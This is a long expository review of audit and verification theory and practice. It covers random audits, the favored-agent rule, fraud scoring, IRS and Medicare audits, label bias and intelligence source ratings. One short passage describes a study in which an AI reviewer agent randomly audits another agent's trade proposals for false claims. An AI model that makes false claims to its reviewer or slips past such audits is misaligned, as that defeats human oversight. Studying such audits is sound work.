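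For example, suppose the return is equally likely to be 40, 80 or 120, and an audit costs 5. A contract that gives the investor half of the return requires an audit after a report of 40 or 80, because an owner who earned 120 could otherwise report less. Under a debt contract, the owner could pay 50 after a return of 80 or 120, and 20 after a return of 40. The investor receives 40 on average under either contract, but the debt contract requires an audit a third of the time instead of two thirds.

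Townsend also shows that random audits can do better. Suppose that an owner who reports 40 pays 20 with or without an audit, but loses everything if an audit exposes a lie. An owner who earned 80 keeps 30 by being honest and 60 by getting away with a lie. Lying therefore gains the owner 30 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so a 50% chance of an audit is enough to deter a risk-neutral owner. An owner who earned 120 has more to lose, so a 30% chance is enough. Auditing half of the low reports keeps both owners honest at half the cost of auditing them all, and owners who dislike risk could be deterred with even fewer audits.

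This result weakens the original explanation of debt, in which a bankrupt firm always faces an audit. Townsend calls the result a major criticism of contracts without randomness. It better fits other practices that Townsend cites, such as the somewhat random timing of government bank audits and the partly random selection of tax returns for audit.

### The favored-agent rule

Fines and payments are not always available. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies problems such as a dean's choice of which university department gets a job slot. Every department wants the slot, and only that department knows how much the university would benefit from giving it the slot. The dean can pay to check a department's claim but can't charge for the slot or fine a liar.

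A department with a weak case loses nothing if it is caught exaggerating, because an honest report wouldn't have won it the slot either. With $F = 0$, the deterrence condition requires a checking probability of 1, so the dean must check any claim strong enough to win the slot. The dean can still save money by deciding in advance who gets the slot when nobody makes a strong claim.

The best rule has a favored department and a threshold. The dean subtracts the cost of a check from each department's claimed value to get its net claim. If no other department's net claim exceeds the threshold, the favored department gets the slot without a check. Otherwise, the dean checks the department with the highest net claim, which may be the favored one, and gives it the slot if the claim is true. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule is essentially of this type or a random choice among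 equally good rules of this type.

To find the threshold, let $t_i$ be the value of giving the slot to department $i$ and $c_i$ the cost of checking it. Define $t_i^*$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(t_i^* - t_i,\, 0)\big] = c_i.$$

The favored department is the one with the highest $t_i^* - c_i$, and this value is the threshold. At the threshold, the dean is indifferent between giving the favored department the slot without checking its claim and comparing that claim with the best rival's. The same cutoff appears in Doval's version of Pandora's box, where the searcher may take a box without opening it.

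Suppose physics and history each have a value spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a check on either costs 8. Then $t_i^*$ is 40 and the threshold is 32. The departments are identical, so the dean can favor either. If the dean favors physics, physics gets the slot without a check whenever history claims less than 40.

| Rule | Average value to the university, minus checking costs |
|---|---|
| Give the slot to either department without a check | 50.0 |
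| Always check the higher claim | 58.7 |
| Favor physics, with a threshold of 32 | 60.8 |
| Know both true values at no cost | 66.7 |

Neither department can gain by lying, whatever the other reports. History can't get the slot without passing a check. If history's claim is low, physics gets the slot whatever it reports. Otherwise, physics has to pass a check too.

A department is more likely to be favored if it is expensive to check, has a high expected value or has a more predictable value. A favored department can still be unlikely to win. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, it gets the good only slightly more than 1% of the time, because its rival is very cheap to check and nearly always has a claim above the threshold.

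Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge two practical drawbacks of the rule. Departments have a reason to make themselves harder to check, and those that the dean doesn't favor may suspect bias. A dean might therefore prefer to treat departments equally, even if this gives a worse result on average.

### Votes and claims in a collective decision

Erlanson and Kleiner (2020), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, apply similar ideas to a choice between a new policy and the status quo. The decision maker wants to adopt the policy if its total effect on the people involved is positive, but each person knows only their own gain or loss. Each person can either cast a vote with a fixed weight or claim a specific gain or loss. A claim's weight is its size minus the cost of checking it. The decision maker adopts the policy if the weights in favor exceed those against.

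The decision maker checks a claim only if it is *decisive*, meaning that the person who made it got the outcome they wanted and would not have gotten it with a simple vote. If the claim turns out to be false, the decision maker reverses the outcome.

For example, suppose a company's division A supports a plan and division B opposes it. A's gain and B's loss are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Checking A costs 8 and checking B costs 2. By Erlanson and Kleiner's formula for two people, A's simple vote has a weight of 32 and B's has a weight of 18. If A claims a gain of 90, its weight rises to 82. If B only votes, the company adopts the plan without a check, because A would have won with a simple vote. If B claims a loss of 60, its weight is 58. A still wins, but would have lost with a simple vote, so the company checks A's claim. It doesn't need to check B's claim, because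 B lost.

Honesty is again each person's best response, whatever the others report. Erlanson and Kleiner prove that requiring this doesn't reduce the decision maker's expected payoff, compared with requiring only that honesty be best on average over the others' reports. *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) proves the same equivalence for the dean's problem.

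Research on checking claims from people who may lie offers practical advice for the European Commission, which weighs the efficiency gains that merging companies claim against the harm to consumers. The Commission might assume a standard gain for companies that provide no evidence, discount claims that are expensive to check, and work out which claims are decisive before checking any.

### Checking one part of a report

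In Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, a speaker describes two facts to a listener who can check only one. The speaker wants the listener to say yes whatever the facts are. For instance, a job applicant describes two previous jobs, and the employer can call only one of the previous managers. The employer can reject the applicant but has no other punishment, so the employer aims to make as few mistakes as possible rather than to prevent every lie.

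Suppose performance in each job is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer wants to hire only if the two numbers add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores the applicant can call the first manager and hire if the number is at least 1/2, but this leads to a mistake 1/4 of the time. If the employer instead lets the applicant choose which manager to call, and hires if that manager reports at least 2/3, the error rate falls to 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

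Their proof uses a limit on errors that also applies to simpler cases. Suppose performance in each job is either good or bad, and the employer wants only applicants who were good in both. An applicant who was good in only one job can still claim to have been good in both. If the employer rejects that claim, an applicant who was good in both is wrongly rejected. If the employer calls the first manager, someone who was good only in the first job can be accepted, and if the employer calls the second manager, someone who was good only in the second job can be. The error probabilities for these three applicants therefore add up to at least 1. If all four combinations of good and bad are equally likely, no rule can have an error rate below 25%.

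Choosing the fact to check at random sometimes helps. In another example, a judge wants to release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but can investigate only one of them. If each testimony has three equally likely versions, investigating a witness at random leads to a mistake 1/6 of the time, compared with 2/9 for the best rule without randomness. In any problem with two facts, the best rule makes a mistake at most 1/3 of the time. Either rejecting everyone or checking a random fact stays within this limit, depending on how common deserving speakers are.

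Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, show that a single random check can sometimes reveal everything. In their model, the sender's payoff depends on what the receiver believes about several qualities. Suppose an applicant's salary is the sum of what the employer believes their two skill levels to be. The employer tests one skill, chosen with probability proportional to its claimed level. If the test exposes a lie, the employer pays for the tested skill at its true level and assumes the other is zero.

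An applicant with skills of 30 and 20 earns 50 by reporting honestly. If the applicant claims 80 and 20 instead, there is an 80% chance that the employer tests the first skill and pays 30, and a 20% chance that the employer tests the second and pays 100. The average salary is 44, so the lie earns less than honesty. If the employer chose the test by tossing a fair coin, the average would be 65 and the lie would earn more. Under the proportional rule, no other lie raises the average salary above the honest one either, so the employer learns both skills from the report and one test.

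This works because an applicant who lies risks losing what their true skills would have gained them. Carroll and Egorov prove that full learning is possible if improving one quality adds no more to the payoff when the other is higher (a submodular payoff), and impossible if it always adds more (a strictly supermodular payoff). Such complements cause trouble in the job that requires two good references, because someone with only one has nothing to lose by lying. The employer would have to check both to deter every lie.

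### Audits when a score decides who benefits

Social services agencies often use a score to decide who receives help, such as housing for homeless people. The score combines facts the agency already has with facts people report about themselves. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, ask how the agency should use a limited number of audits. Without audits, the agency can ensure honesty only by ignoring the self-reported facts. In their model, a person caught lying in an audit loses the benefit, which is worth 1, and pays a fine $c$. If the probability of an audit is $p$, a lie that would otherwise secure the benefit has no expected gain when $(1+c)p \ge 1$, which is the deterrence condition in different units.

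Suppose first that everyone who scores above a threshold gets the benefit. A report is *suspicious* if it puts someone above the threshold but the facts the agency already has allow the truth to be below it. Estornell and colleagues prove that the best policy is to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. Every successful lie brings the same benefit, so people would choose the one least likely to be audited. The agency can reduce this greatest temptation to lie by moving audits toward that report, until all the chances are equal. It shouldn't audit reports that must be true, and it should always audit a report that can't be true.

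In the example with 1,000 people and a $300 fine, suppose 200 people qualify for a $100 benefit and the agency audits only those who claim it. If everyone else is honest, a person considering a lie faces about a 50% chance of an audit, twice the level needed for deterrence. But if more than 200 unqualified people claim, the chance falls below 25% and lying becomes profitable. Universal honesty and universal lying are therefore both stable. Estornell and colleagues' guarantee covers only the honest outcome, because it applies to one person deviating while everyone else tells the truth.

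Fixing the number of benefits makes the chance of an audit more predictable. If only the 200 highest scorers are selected and the agency audits 100 of them at random, each selected person faces a 50% chance of an audit, however many others lie. But auditing the selected people uniformly is no longer always best. Some false reports would rarely rank high enough to win a benefit, so the agency may do better by auditing those reports less often and others more.

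If $B$ audits are spread uniformly over $k$ selected people, the greatest gain from lying is still at most $1-(1+c)B/k$ above the gain under the best policy, or equal to it if that number is negative. With $c = 3$, 200 benefits and 20 audits, the difference is at most 60% of the benefit's value. Uniform auditing is also optimal if the aim is to limit the gain from lying no matter what other people report.

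Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. With a threshold, the hard part is working out which reports must be true. Once the agency knows that, it can easily compute the policy. With a fixed number of benefits, finding the best policy can be hard even with four people and even if the agency can easily identify those reports. Measuring how much people could still gain by lying is #P-hard even with two people, though simulation can estimate it. With a threshold, this gain can also be calculated exactly and quickly for some common scoring formulas, including piecewise linear and logistic ones, if the probabilities of people's characteristics are simple enough.

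### Keeping the promise to check

The agency has a reason to break its promise to check reports. If the threat works and everyone reports honestly, the checks will find nothing and the agency could save money by skipping them, but people who expect it to skip them will lie.

Suppose the agency can't commit to a policy. Each check costs $40, and catching a liar brings in $400, including a $300 fine. The agency wouldn't check if nobody lied, but if everybody lied it would check every report, and then nobody would want to lie. In the only stable outcome, the agency checks 25% of reports and 10% of reports are false. A check then brings in $40 on average, just enough to cover its cost. A committed agency could check the same 25% and have no false reports.

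A promise to audit is more credible when the law requires a certain number of audits, when a budget is reserved for them, or when cases are drawn at random in public. An agency that deals with the same people every year also has a reputation to protect. In some problems, commitment is unnecessary. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the listener's best rule in their model is credible, because the speaker's best strategy leaves the listener with beliefs that make following the rule worthwhile. Erlanson and Kleiner point out that a similar result for models in which people present evidence doesn't extend to costly verification.

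When members of the public decide for themselves whether to check a statement, making checks easier does not always help them. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), the sender responds to easier checking by making public statements less informative.

### Unknown and limited penalties

The deterrence condition depends on what people believe about audits and fines. With a $900 fine and a 10% chance of a check, lying gains nothing on average. If people believe the chance is 8%, they expect to gain $20 by lying. A small misunderstanding can therefore make a policy set exactly at the threshold fail completely. An agency that doesn't know how people respond to real audits should set the audit rate or the fine above the threshold.

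Fines are also limited by law and by what people can pay. Ben-Porath and colleagues extend their model to limited fines, assuming that every department values the slot equally. If the fine is worth three times as much as the slot, the dean needs to carry out only 25% of the checks the original rule requires. This reduces the effective cost of a check from 8 to 2 and lowers the value history must claim to be considered from 40 to 20.

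Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties*, consider a prize whose winner faces a limited penalty for a false claim. With many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks the winner from them at random. Weaker candidates are less tempted to lie because they have some chance of winning honestly.

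### Collusion

An auditor who finds a lie may accept a bribe to ignore it. If an exposed liar loses a $100 gain and pays a $300 fine, exposure costs $400, so the liar would pay a $200 bribe to avoid it. If auditors accept $200, lying has an expected payoff of $100 - 200p$, where $p$ is the probability of an audit, and the probability needed to deter lying rises from 25% to 50%. If they accept less than $100, lying is profitable even when everyone is audited.

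The agency could pay auditors $300 for each lie they report, so that they would refuse smaller bribes. The chance of an audit would then need to be about 33%, but auditors would have a reason to falsely accuse people of lying. A second auditor who rechecks a random sample of cases can help reduce both bribery and false accusations. Ben-Porath and colleagues mention the risk of corruption in allocating free hospital beds but leave it out of their model.

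People who report can also collude. Suppose the slot would be worth 90 in history and 30 in physics, the department the dean favors. Physics could offer history something in return for claiming only 10. The dean would then give physics the slot without a check and get a value of 30, instead of the 82 left after paying to check history. The guarantee that honesty is best, whatever others report, applies only to departments acting separately, so it doesn't rule out such a deal.

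### Inaccurate audits

If an audit detects a lie with probability $d$, the deterrence condition becomes $pd \ge g/(g+F)$. With a $300 fine and audits that detect 80% of lies, the agency has to audit 31.25% of reports instead of 25%.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applies a similar condition to AI agents and adds the effort of preparing a report, so a lie that takes more work than the truth needs less auditing. In the paper's simulation, one agent built on the language model GPT-4.1 proposed trades and another reviewed them, with random audits of up to four claims per proposal. If one of four claims is false and the reviewer checks one random claim in half of the proposals, the chance of checking the false one is 12.5%. Approvals of bad trades stayed low across the audit settings tested, so it is hard to tell how much the audits contributed.

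Audits can also punish honest people. Suppose an audit detects 80% of lies but wrongly accuses 10% of the honest people it examines, who then pay the fine $F$. This makes honesty less attractive, so the agency needs to audit more often. If a successful lie gains \$100, the agency needs to audit with probability $100/(0.8(100+F) - 0.1F)$.

| Fine | Chance of an audit needed | Average fine per honest person |
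|---|---|---|
| $300 | 34.5% | $10.34 |
| $900 | 14.1% | $12.68 |
| $9,000 | 1.6% | $14.11 |

If there were no errors, the agency could save money by making fines enormous and audits extremely rare. When errors are possible, larger fines still reduce the number of audits, but they also increase the average burden on honest people and concentrate it on fewer of them. With a $9,000 fine, about 16 in 10,000 honest people pay 90 times what they could have gained by lying.

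Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a rule close to the favored-agent rule remains nearly optimal when checks are almost perfect. If checks are pure noise, the dean should ignore all claims and choose the department with the highest expected value. This is the same as favoring that department and setting a threshold that no rival can reach. Their paper leaves open what the dean should do when checks are moderately accurate.

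## Fraud detection and audits

Organizations that look for fraud can investigate only a small share of the reports they receive. An insurer, for example, sends suspicious claims to a specialist team and pays the rest. As Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) explain in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, insurers traditionally picked out suspicious claims with rules written by experts. Many now use a screening score, which is a statistical model's estimate of the probability that a claim is fraudulent. The claims with the highest scores aren't always the ones most worth investigating.

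### Three targets

Suppose an insurer receives three types of claim. An audit costs $250 and always reveals the truth, and the insurer pays every claim it doesn't audit.

| Type of claim | Probability of fraud | Size of a false claim | Expected recovery per audit | False claims deterred per audit, in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen phone | 40% | $500 | $200 | $100 |
| Car repair | 20% | $2,000 | $400 | $4,000 |
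| Crash injury | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

The last column depends on how other customers respond. In this example, each audit of a repair claim discourages two false claims of $2,000, while every five audits of phone claims discourage one false claim of $500. Criminal gangs stage the false injury claims and ignore the risk of an audit.

An insurer that wants to find fraud as often as possible audits phone claims first, one that wants to recover the most money starts with injury claims, and one that wants to deter the most fraud starts with repair claims. Expected recovery is the value of an audit if audits don't change what people claim. With deterrence included, the total benefit per audit is $4,400 for repairs, $2,000 for injuries and $300 for phones, so the insurer with the highest success rate would be auditing the claims that are least valuable to audit. Phone audits are still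 worth making because, although each recovers $50 less than it costs, deterrence more than makes up the difference.

Past cases provide data on the first two targets. *GraphFC* (2023), a system for choosing which imports customs officers should inspect, predicts the probability that an importer has undervalued the goods and the revenue an inspection would raise. Deterrence is harder to estimate because it depends on what people would have done under a different audit policy.

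### Risk scores and random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) conducts *operational audits* to collect unpaid tax, and selects many of them using risk scores. It also conducts *research audits*, which examine a random sample of returns almost line by line. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022) reported that the sample was about 15,000 returns a year and shrinking. The IRS uses this sample to estimate total underreported tax and to train one of its main risk scores. It doesn't use operational audits for either purpose, because they cover only returns that already looked suspicious or met some other criterion.

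Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and estimate total underreporting. They simulated this using research audits from 2006 to 2014 with known results. In each simulated year, a program selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received their audit results a year later.

Their method predicts how much underreported tax an audit of each return would find and groups returns with similar predictions. It then repeatedly picks a group at random, favoring those with higher predictions, and picks a return at random within it. Each return's chance of selection is known, so inverse-probability weights give an unbiased estimate of total underreported tax. The table compares two versions of this method with simpler methods.

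| Method | Underreported tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| New method, favoring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
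| New method, favoring accuracy | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Making a tenth of the audits random reduced the money found by about 5% and the bias by more than half. The size of the revenue loss is uncertain because the confidence intervals for all the methods except random selection overlap.

The new method is nearly unbiased, but it isn't the most accurate in a single year. Its estimates were typically off by 25% or more, counting both bias and random variation, compared with about 10% for the method that used 10% random audits and a model to estimate the total. Henderson and colleagues still consider the biased estimates unacceptable for many public uses. One reason to agree is that averaging over several years tends to cancel random errors but not a constant bias. The replay also treated people's tax returns as fixed, so it couldn't measure whether audits deter misreporting.

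### Revenue per dollar across incomes

The audits that find the most tax may also be the most expensive. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) used IRS time logs and internal accounts to calculate the full cost of in-person audits of returns filed for 2010 to 2014. Auditors' pay for the hours they spent on audits made up only 20% of that cost. On average, each dollar spent on audits initially raised $2.17.

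| Income group | Average cost of an audit | Initial revenue per dollar | Initial revenue per extra dollar if audits expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $0.96 | $1.31 |
| Top 1% | $11,382 | $4.25 | $5.82 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $6.29 | $8.62 |

The last column relies on a natural experiment. Audit rates fell by 40% over the period, but revenue per hour of auditing stayed about the same, which suggests that the IRS hadn't cut the least productive audits first. Restoring those audits should therefore raise about as much revenue per audit as the average, and each should cost less than the average because about 27% of the total cost is fixed.

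Boning and colleagues also compared people the IRS had randomly picked for audit with similar people it hadn't picked. Over the next 14 years, the audited people paid additional taxes worth 3.2 times what the audit itself had raised. When these payments are included, an extra dollar spent on audits returns just over $5 in the bottom half of incomes and nearly $13 between the 90th and 99th percentiles. An audit in the bottom half can therefore be worthwhile even though its initial revenue doesn't cover its average cost.

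The effect of an audit on later taxes was similar across incomes, though the estimates for the top 1% were imprecise. Including this effect raises the return on auditing every group without changing how the groups rank, unlike deterrence in the insurance example. But the effect was measured only for people who had been audited, not for those who reported honestly because they feared an audit.

### How the target affects racial disparity

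The choice of target can also determine who gets audited. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighborhoods and tested the method against records in which people had stated their race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

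Much of the gap in audit rates was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers with low incomes. The IRS audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Differences in underreported tax couldn't fully explain this, because the IRS audited Black claimants at higher rates at every level of underreporting.

Elzayn and colleagues used random research audits to simulate other ways of selecting the same number of claimants.

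| How the IRS selects claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total underreporting, if known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest overclaimed credits, if known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

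Targeting overclaimed credits produced a racial gap close to the real one, but targeting total underreporting reversed it. When the true amounts were known, 80% of the returns with the largest overclaimed credits wrongly claimed a child or other dependent, while 86% of those with the largest total underreporting understated business income. Unlike hidden income, credits have a maximum value, and the people who hid the most income were disproportionately not Black.

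According to public documents, the main IRS program for these audits looks for overclaimed credits, so Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the choice of target contributed substantially to the disparity. Prediction errors widened it further, as the last two rows show. Targeting total underreporting instead would find more unpaid tax per audit, but the audits would cost more because business income is harder to check.

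### Insurance claims and red flags

Tax audits show how much it matters who is audited, but not how an organization should combine a score with deterrence. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) models insurance fraud. Customers differ in how reluctant they are to cheat, and each considers the chance of an audit before deciding whether to make a false claim. The insurer sees warning signs, such as a customer who won't provide original documents or who presses for a quick settlement.

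The insurer ranks every combination of flags by how much more common it is in false claims than in honest ones, and audits every claim whose combination ranks above a threshold. The threshold should be lower for groups that cheat more often or respond more strongly to the risk of an audit. Customers who can't control or foresee their flags can't predict whether they will be audited, even though the insurer doesn't choose claims at random.

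When the model was applied to a large European car insurer, the average claim was €1,284 and an audit cost €280. If audits had no deterrent effect, the insurer should audit a claim when its probability of fraud exceeds 280/1,284, or about 22%. With 13 red flags and an overall fraud rate of 8%, the insurer would audit 9.23% of claims, catch 67% of the false ones, and save €21 million, or 41% of the cost of fraud, after paying for the audits.

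The threshold should be lower when audits deter fraud. Auditing a claim with a 15% chance of being false recovers only €193 on average, but may be worthwhile if it makes other people less likely to cheat. Dionne and colleagues therefore advise against running the investigation team as a profit center, since such a team would refuse these audits. A fixed bonus for each false claim found causes a similar problem, because investigators would avoid groups where fraud is harder to find, so the bonus should be larger in those groups.

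The estimated savings depend on the quality of the data. Of 857 files the insurer had sent to its investigators, the study counted 673 as fraudulent, including cases where investigators only suspected fraud. The model may therefore have partly learned what makes investigators suspicious.

### Medicare audits

Audits by Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, provide direct evidence on deterrence. Medicare hired private firms to review hospital stays and reclaim payments for unnecessary ones, and paid the firms a share of what they reclaimed. At their peak, the audits covered 4% of admissions. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) compared neighboring hospitals across the borders between the firms' regions, before and after a major expansion of the audits in 2011.

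Increasing the share of admissions audited by one percentage point reduced admissions by about 2%, and the reduction lasted even when auditing slowed in later years. Per hospital, the increase cost Medicare about $88,000 in fees by 2015 and recovered $232,000, after refunds under a legal settlement. Total savings were $2.08 million, 89% of which came from deterrence, as hospitals admitted fewer patients. Medicare therefore saved about $24 for each dollar it spent, compared with less than $3 if only recovered money is counted. If Medicare had kept all the payments it reclaimed, it would have saved $29 per dollar, with 72% of the savings coming from deterrence.

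Hospitals also spent money complying with the audits, even if they hadn't broken any rules. For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration. The higher estimate comes to $455,000 per hospital, about five times what Medicare paid the auditors. At that estimate, Medicare saved about $3.80 for each dollar that it and the hospitals spent. Most of the hospitals' spending came in a single year, which suggests that it went to investments such as software for checking whether a patient needs to be admitted, rather than to ongoing paperwork.

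Shi tested whether the audits lowered spending by denying patients care they needed. A rule introduced in 2013 exempted hospital stays lasting past two midnights from audits. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to qualify for the exemption than those who arrived just before, so their stays were more likely to be audited. Hospitals became less likely to admit the later arrivals, by up to 25% for patients of medium severity, but these patients were no more likely to return within 30 days. This is good evidence that the audits mainly prevented unnecessary admissions, although patients can be harmed without returning.

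### Cases that nobody investigated

A model that predicts fraud needs past cases labeled as fraudulent or honest, but investigators produce reliable labels only for the cases they examine. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes an additional problem for payment companies. A complaint may later reveal that an approved payment was fraudulent, but when a company automatically blocks a payment, no such complaint follows, and the company may never learn whether the payment was honest.

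Treating every uninvestigated case as honest can make past audit choices look justified. Suppose 5% of claims are false in both the north and the south of a country, and an insurer audits a random 40% of northern claims and 10% of southern ones. It confirms fraud in 2% of all northern claims and 0.5% of southern ones. A model trained on these labels will rate northern claims as four times as risky. If the insurer then moves more audits to the north, the next set of labels will make the difference look even larger.

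*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) instead treats cases without confirmed fraud as unlabeled. It estimates the share of fraud that went unrecorded and assumes that every fraudulent case was equally likely to be missed. If so, the missing labels reduce every estimated probability by the same factor and don't change the ranking. The assumption fails in the example, where the insurer misses 60% of northern fraud and 90% of southern fraud, and it is likely to fail wherever auditors use a score to choose cases.

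Accuracy figures based on past enforcement are misleading for the same reason. In a simulated task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), the AI model GPT-6 Astra had to identify couriers who stole orders. As its instructions suggested, it used past enforcement decisions as labels. The classifier it built ranked a labeled thief above another courier 93% of the time, but that figure measures how well the classifier reproduces earlier decisions, including any mistakes in them.

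Always auditing the highest-scoring claims can also leave a model's errors uncorrected, because nobody investigates the types of claim it wrongly scores as safe. In simulations by Revelas and colleagues, a model used this way could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud however many claims were investigated. Choosing claims at random, with chances proportional to their predicted probability of fraud, appeared to solve the problem. In the tax replay, however, auditing only the returns with the highest predictions raised as much money as any other method. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the returns were so varied, and the predictions so imprecise, that even this approach covered many kinds of return.

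### The price of random checks

When fraud is rare, random checks catch far less of it than targeted checks. In the case study in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), only about 0.2% of card transactions were fraudulent. Suppose a bank checks the 100 transactions it ranks as most suspicious each day, and each of the ten lowest-ranked of these has a 20% chance of being fraudulent. If the bank replaced those ten with random transactions, it would lose two fraud detections a day on average and gain about one every 50 days.

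In return, the bank learns how common fraud is among the payments it approves automatically. If 300 random checks of these payments find no fraud, it can be 95% confident that less than 1% of them are fraudulent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 fraud-free checks, or 300 days at ten a day.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses random checks to decide which payments a company may approve or block without human review. These are checks of payments that would otherwise have needed no review. The company sets separate limits on the share of approved payments that are fraudulent and the share of blocked payments that are honest. It automates a decision only in fraud-score ranges where the checks support it, and analysts review everything else. The results in the table come from simulated audits on public data and assume that fraud patterns didn't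 change between the checks and the decisions.

| Data | Automated | Analyst review | Random checks | Total workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 15.6% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67.4% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 18.7% | 24.4% | 43.1% |

On Elliptic++, a dataset of Bitcoin transactions, random checks took more work than reviewing the cases left for analysts. Adding checks can prevent delays in automation, but too many use up the time that automation was supposed to save.

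### False accusations and unequal burdens

Even a good screening score leads to investigations of many honest people. In Dionne and colleagues' calibration, the insurer audits only 4% of honest claims, but with 500,000 claims that means auditing about 19,500 honest customers, compared with 26,700 fraudulent claims. One reply is that a high score leads only to an investigation, which then clears the innocent. Better targeting also reduces pointless audits. In the tax replay, it cut the share of audits that found almost nothing from 53% to about 37%.

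This reply is weaker when the investigation can go wrong. Elzayn and colleagues report that the IRS conducted about 70% of its audits by mail. If the taxpayer didn't respond in time, the IRS generally rejected the item in question. An honest person who didn't understand the letter could therefore lose a benefit, and the audit would look like a success. Recording these cases separately from proven violations would at least keep the next model from learning that similar people cheat.

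The burden also falls unevenly on honest people. In the insurance study, the fraud rate was 5.8% in one group and 10.0% among otherwise similar customers who had only third-party cover. The best audit policy checked 6.4% of claims in the first group and 15.8% in the second. The reported success rates imply that an honest claimant's chance of an audit was about 2.6% in the first group and 5.4% in the second. Insurers can defend some difference by pointing to the higher fraud rate, but honest customers in the second group are still audited more often because of other people's fraud.

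That defense doesn't settle which kind of fraud to look for. Selecting tax credit claimants by their predicted total underreporting would find more unpaid tax, but it would reverse the racial disparity, with the IRS auditing other claimants at almost four times the rate for Black claimants. Neither target produces equal rates, so an agency has to justify its choice of target as well as the accuracy of its predictions. The cost to taxpayers also matters. Boning and colleagues estimate that raising a dollar of net revenue from additional audits costs taxpayers $1.40 in the bottom half of incomes and $1.13 between the 90th and 99th percentiles, including the burden of the audit.

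### Offenders who adapt

People who commit fraud may learn which red flags attract attention, which is one reason the IRS keeps details of its selection methods secret. Dionne and colleagues show that a flag can remain useful even if some offenders can hide it. Suppose a flag normally appears in 30% of false claims and 5% of honest ones. If half of the offenders learn to hide it, it still appears in 15% of false claims, three times the rate among honest ones. It becomes useless only when five out of six can hide it. As more offenders learn to hide the flag, the insurer should give it less weight, but can still audit every claim whose score is above a threshold.

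Offenders can also switch to a kind of fraud that was absent from the data used to build the score. Random checks can detect it, but their results go out of date. Deng proves that past checks can't guarantee anything about current fraud without some assumption about how quickly it changes, so the company has to choose an allowance for change in advance. Suppose it wants at most 1% of approved payments to be fraudulent, its checks are 30 days old on average, and it allows for the rate to rise by 0.02 percentage points a day. The rate could then have risen by 0.6 percentage points since the checks, so they must show a rate below 0.4%. This takes about 750 checks that find no fraud, compared with 300 if the rate were assumed constant. Once the checks are 50 days old on average, the allowance takes up the full 1%, and no number of checks is enough.

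Some adaptation is what audits are meant to achieve, as with the hospitals that cut unnecessary admissions.

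## Intelligence analysis

Tax agencies and insurers handle thousands of similar cases, so they can learn from past audits which kinds tend to be fraudulent. But intelligence analysts often face a single question, such as whether a country is building a weapon, with many reports drawn from informants, intercepted messages and satellite images. Some informants may be mistaken or lying, and an adversary may have planted others. To confirm a report, an analyst can request another interview with the source or a new image, look for someone with separate access to the same facts, or trace the report to its origin. These checks take time and may use up an ally's goodwill, and contacting an agent again can endanger the agent.

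Analysts mostly use judgment to choose which reports to confirm, helped by ratings of how far to trust each one. A rating works like a screening score, but it doesn't show whether confirming the report could change the decision.

### Rating sources and reports

The most common rating system is the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. Analysts rate the source with a letter and the information with a number.

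| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Whoever rates a report is supposed to choose the letter and the number independently. A surprising rumor from a trusted informant might therefore get an A4, and a known liar's story might get an E1 if other sources confirm it.

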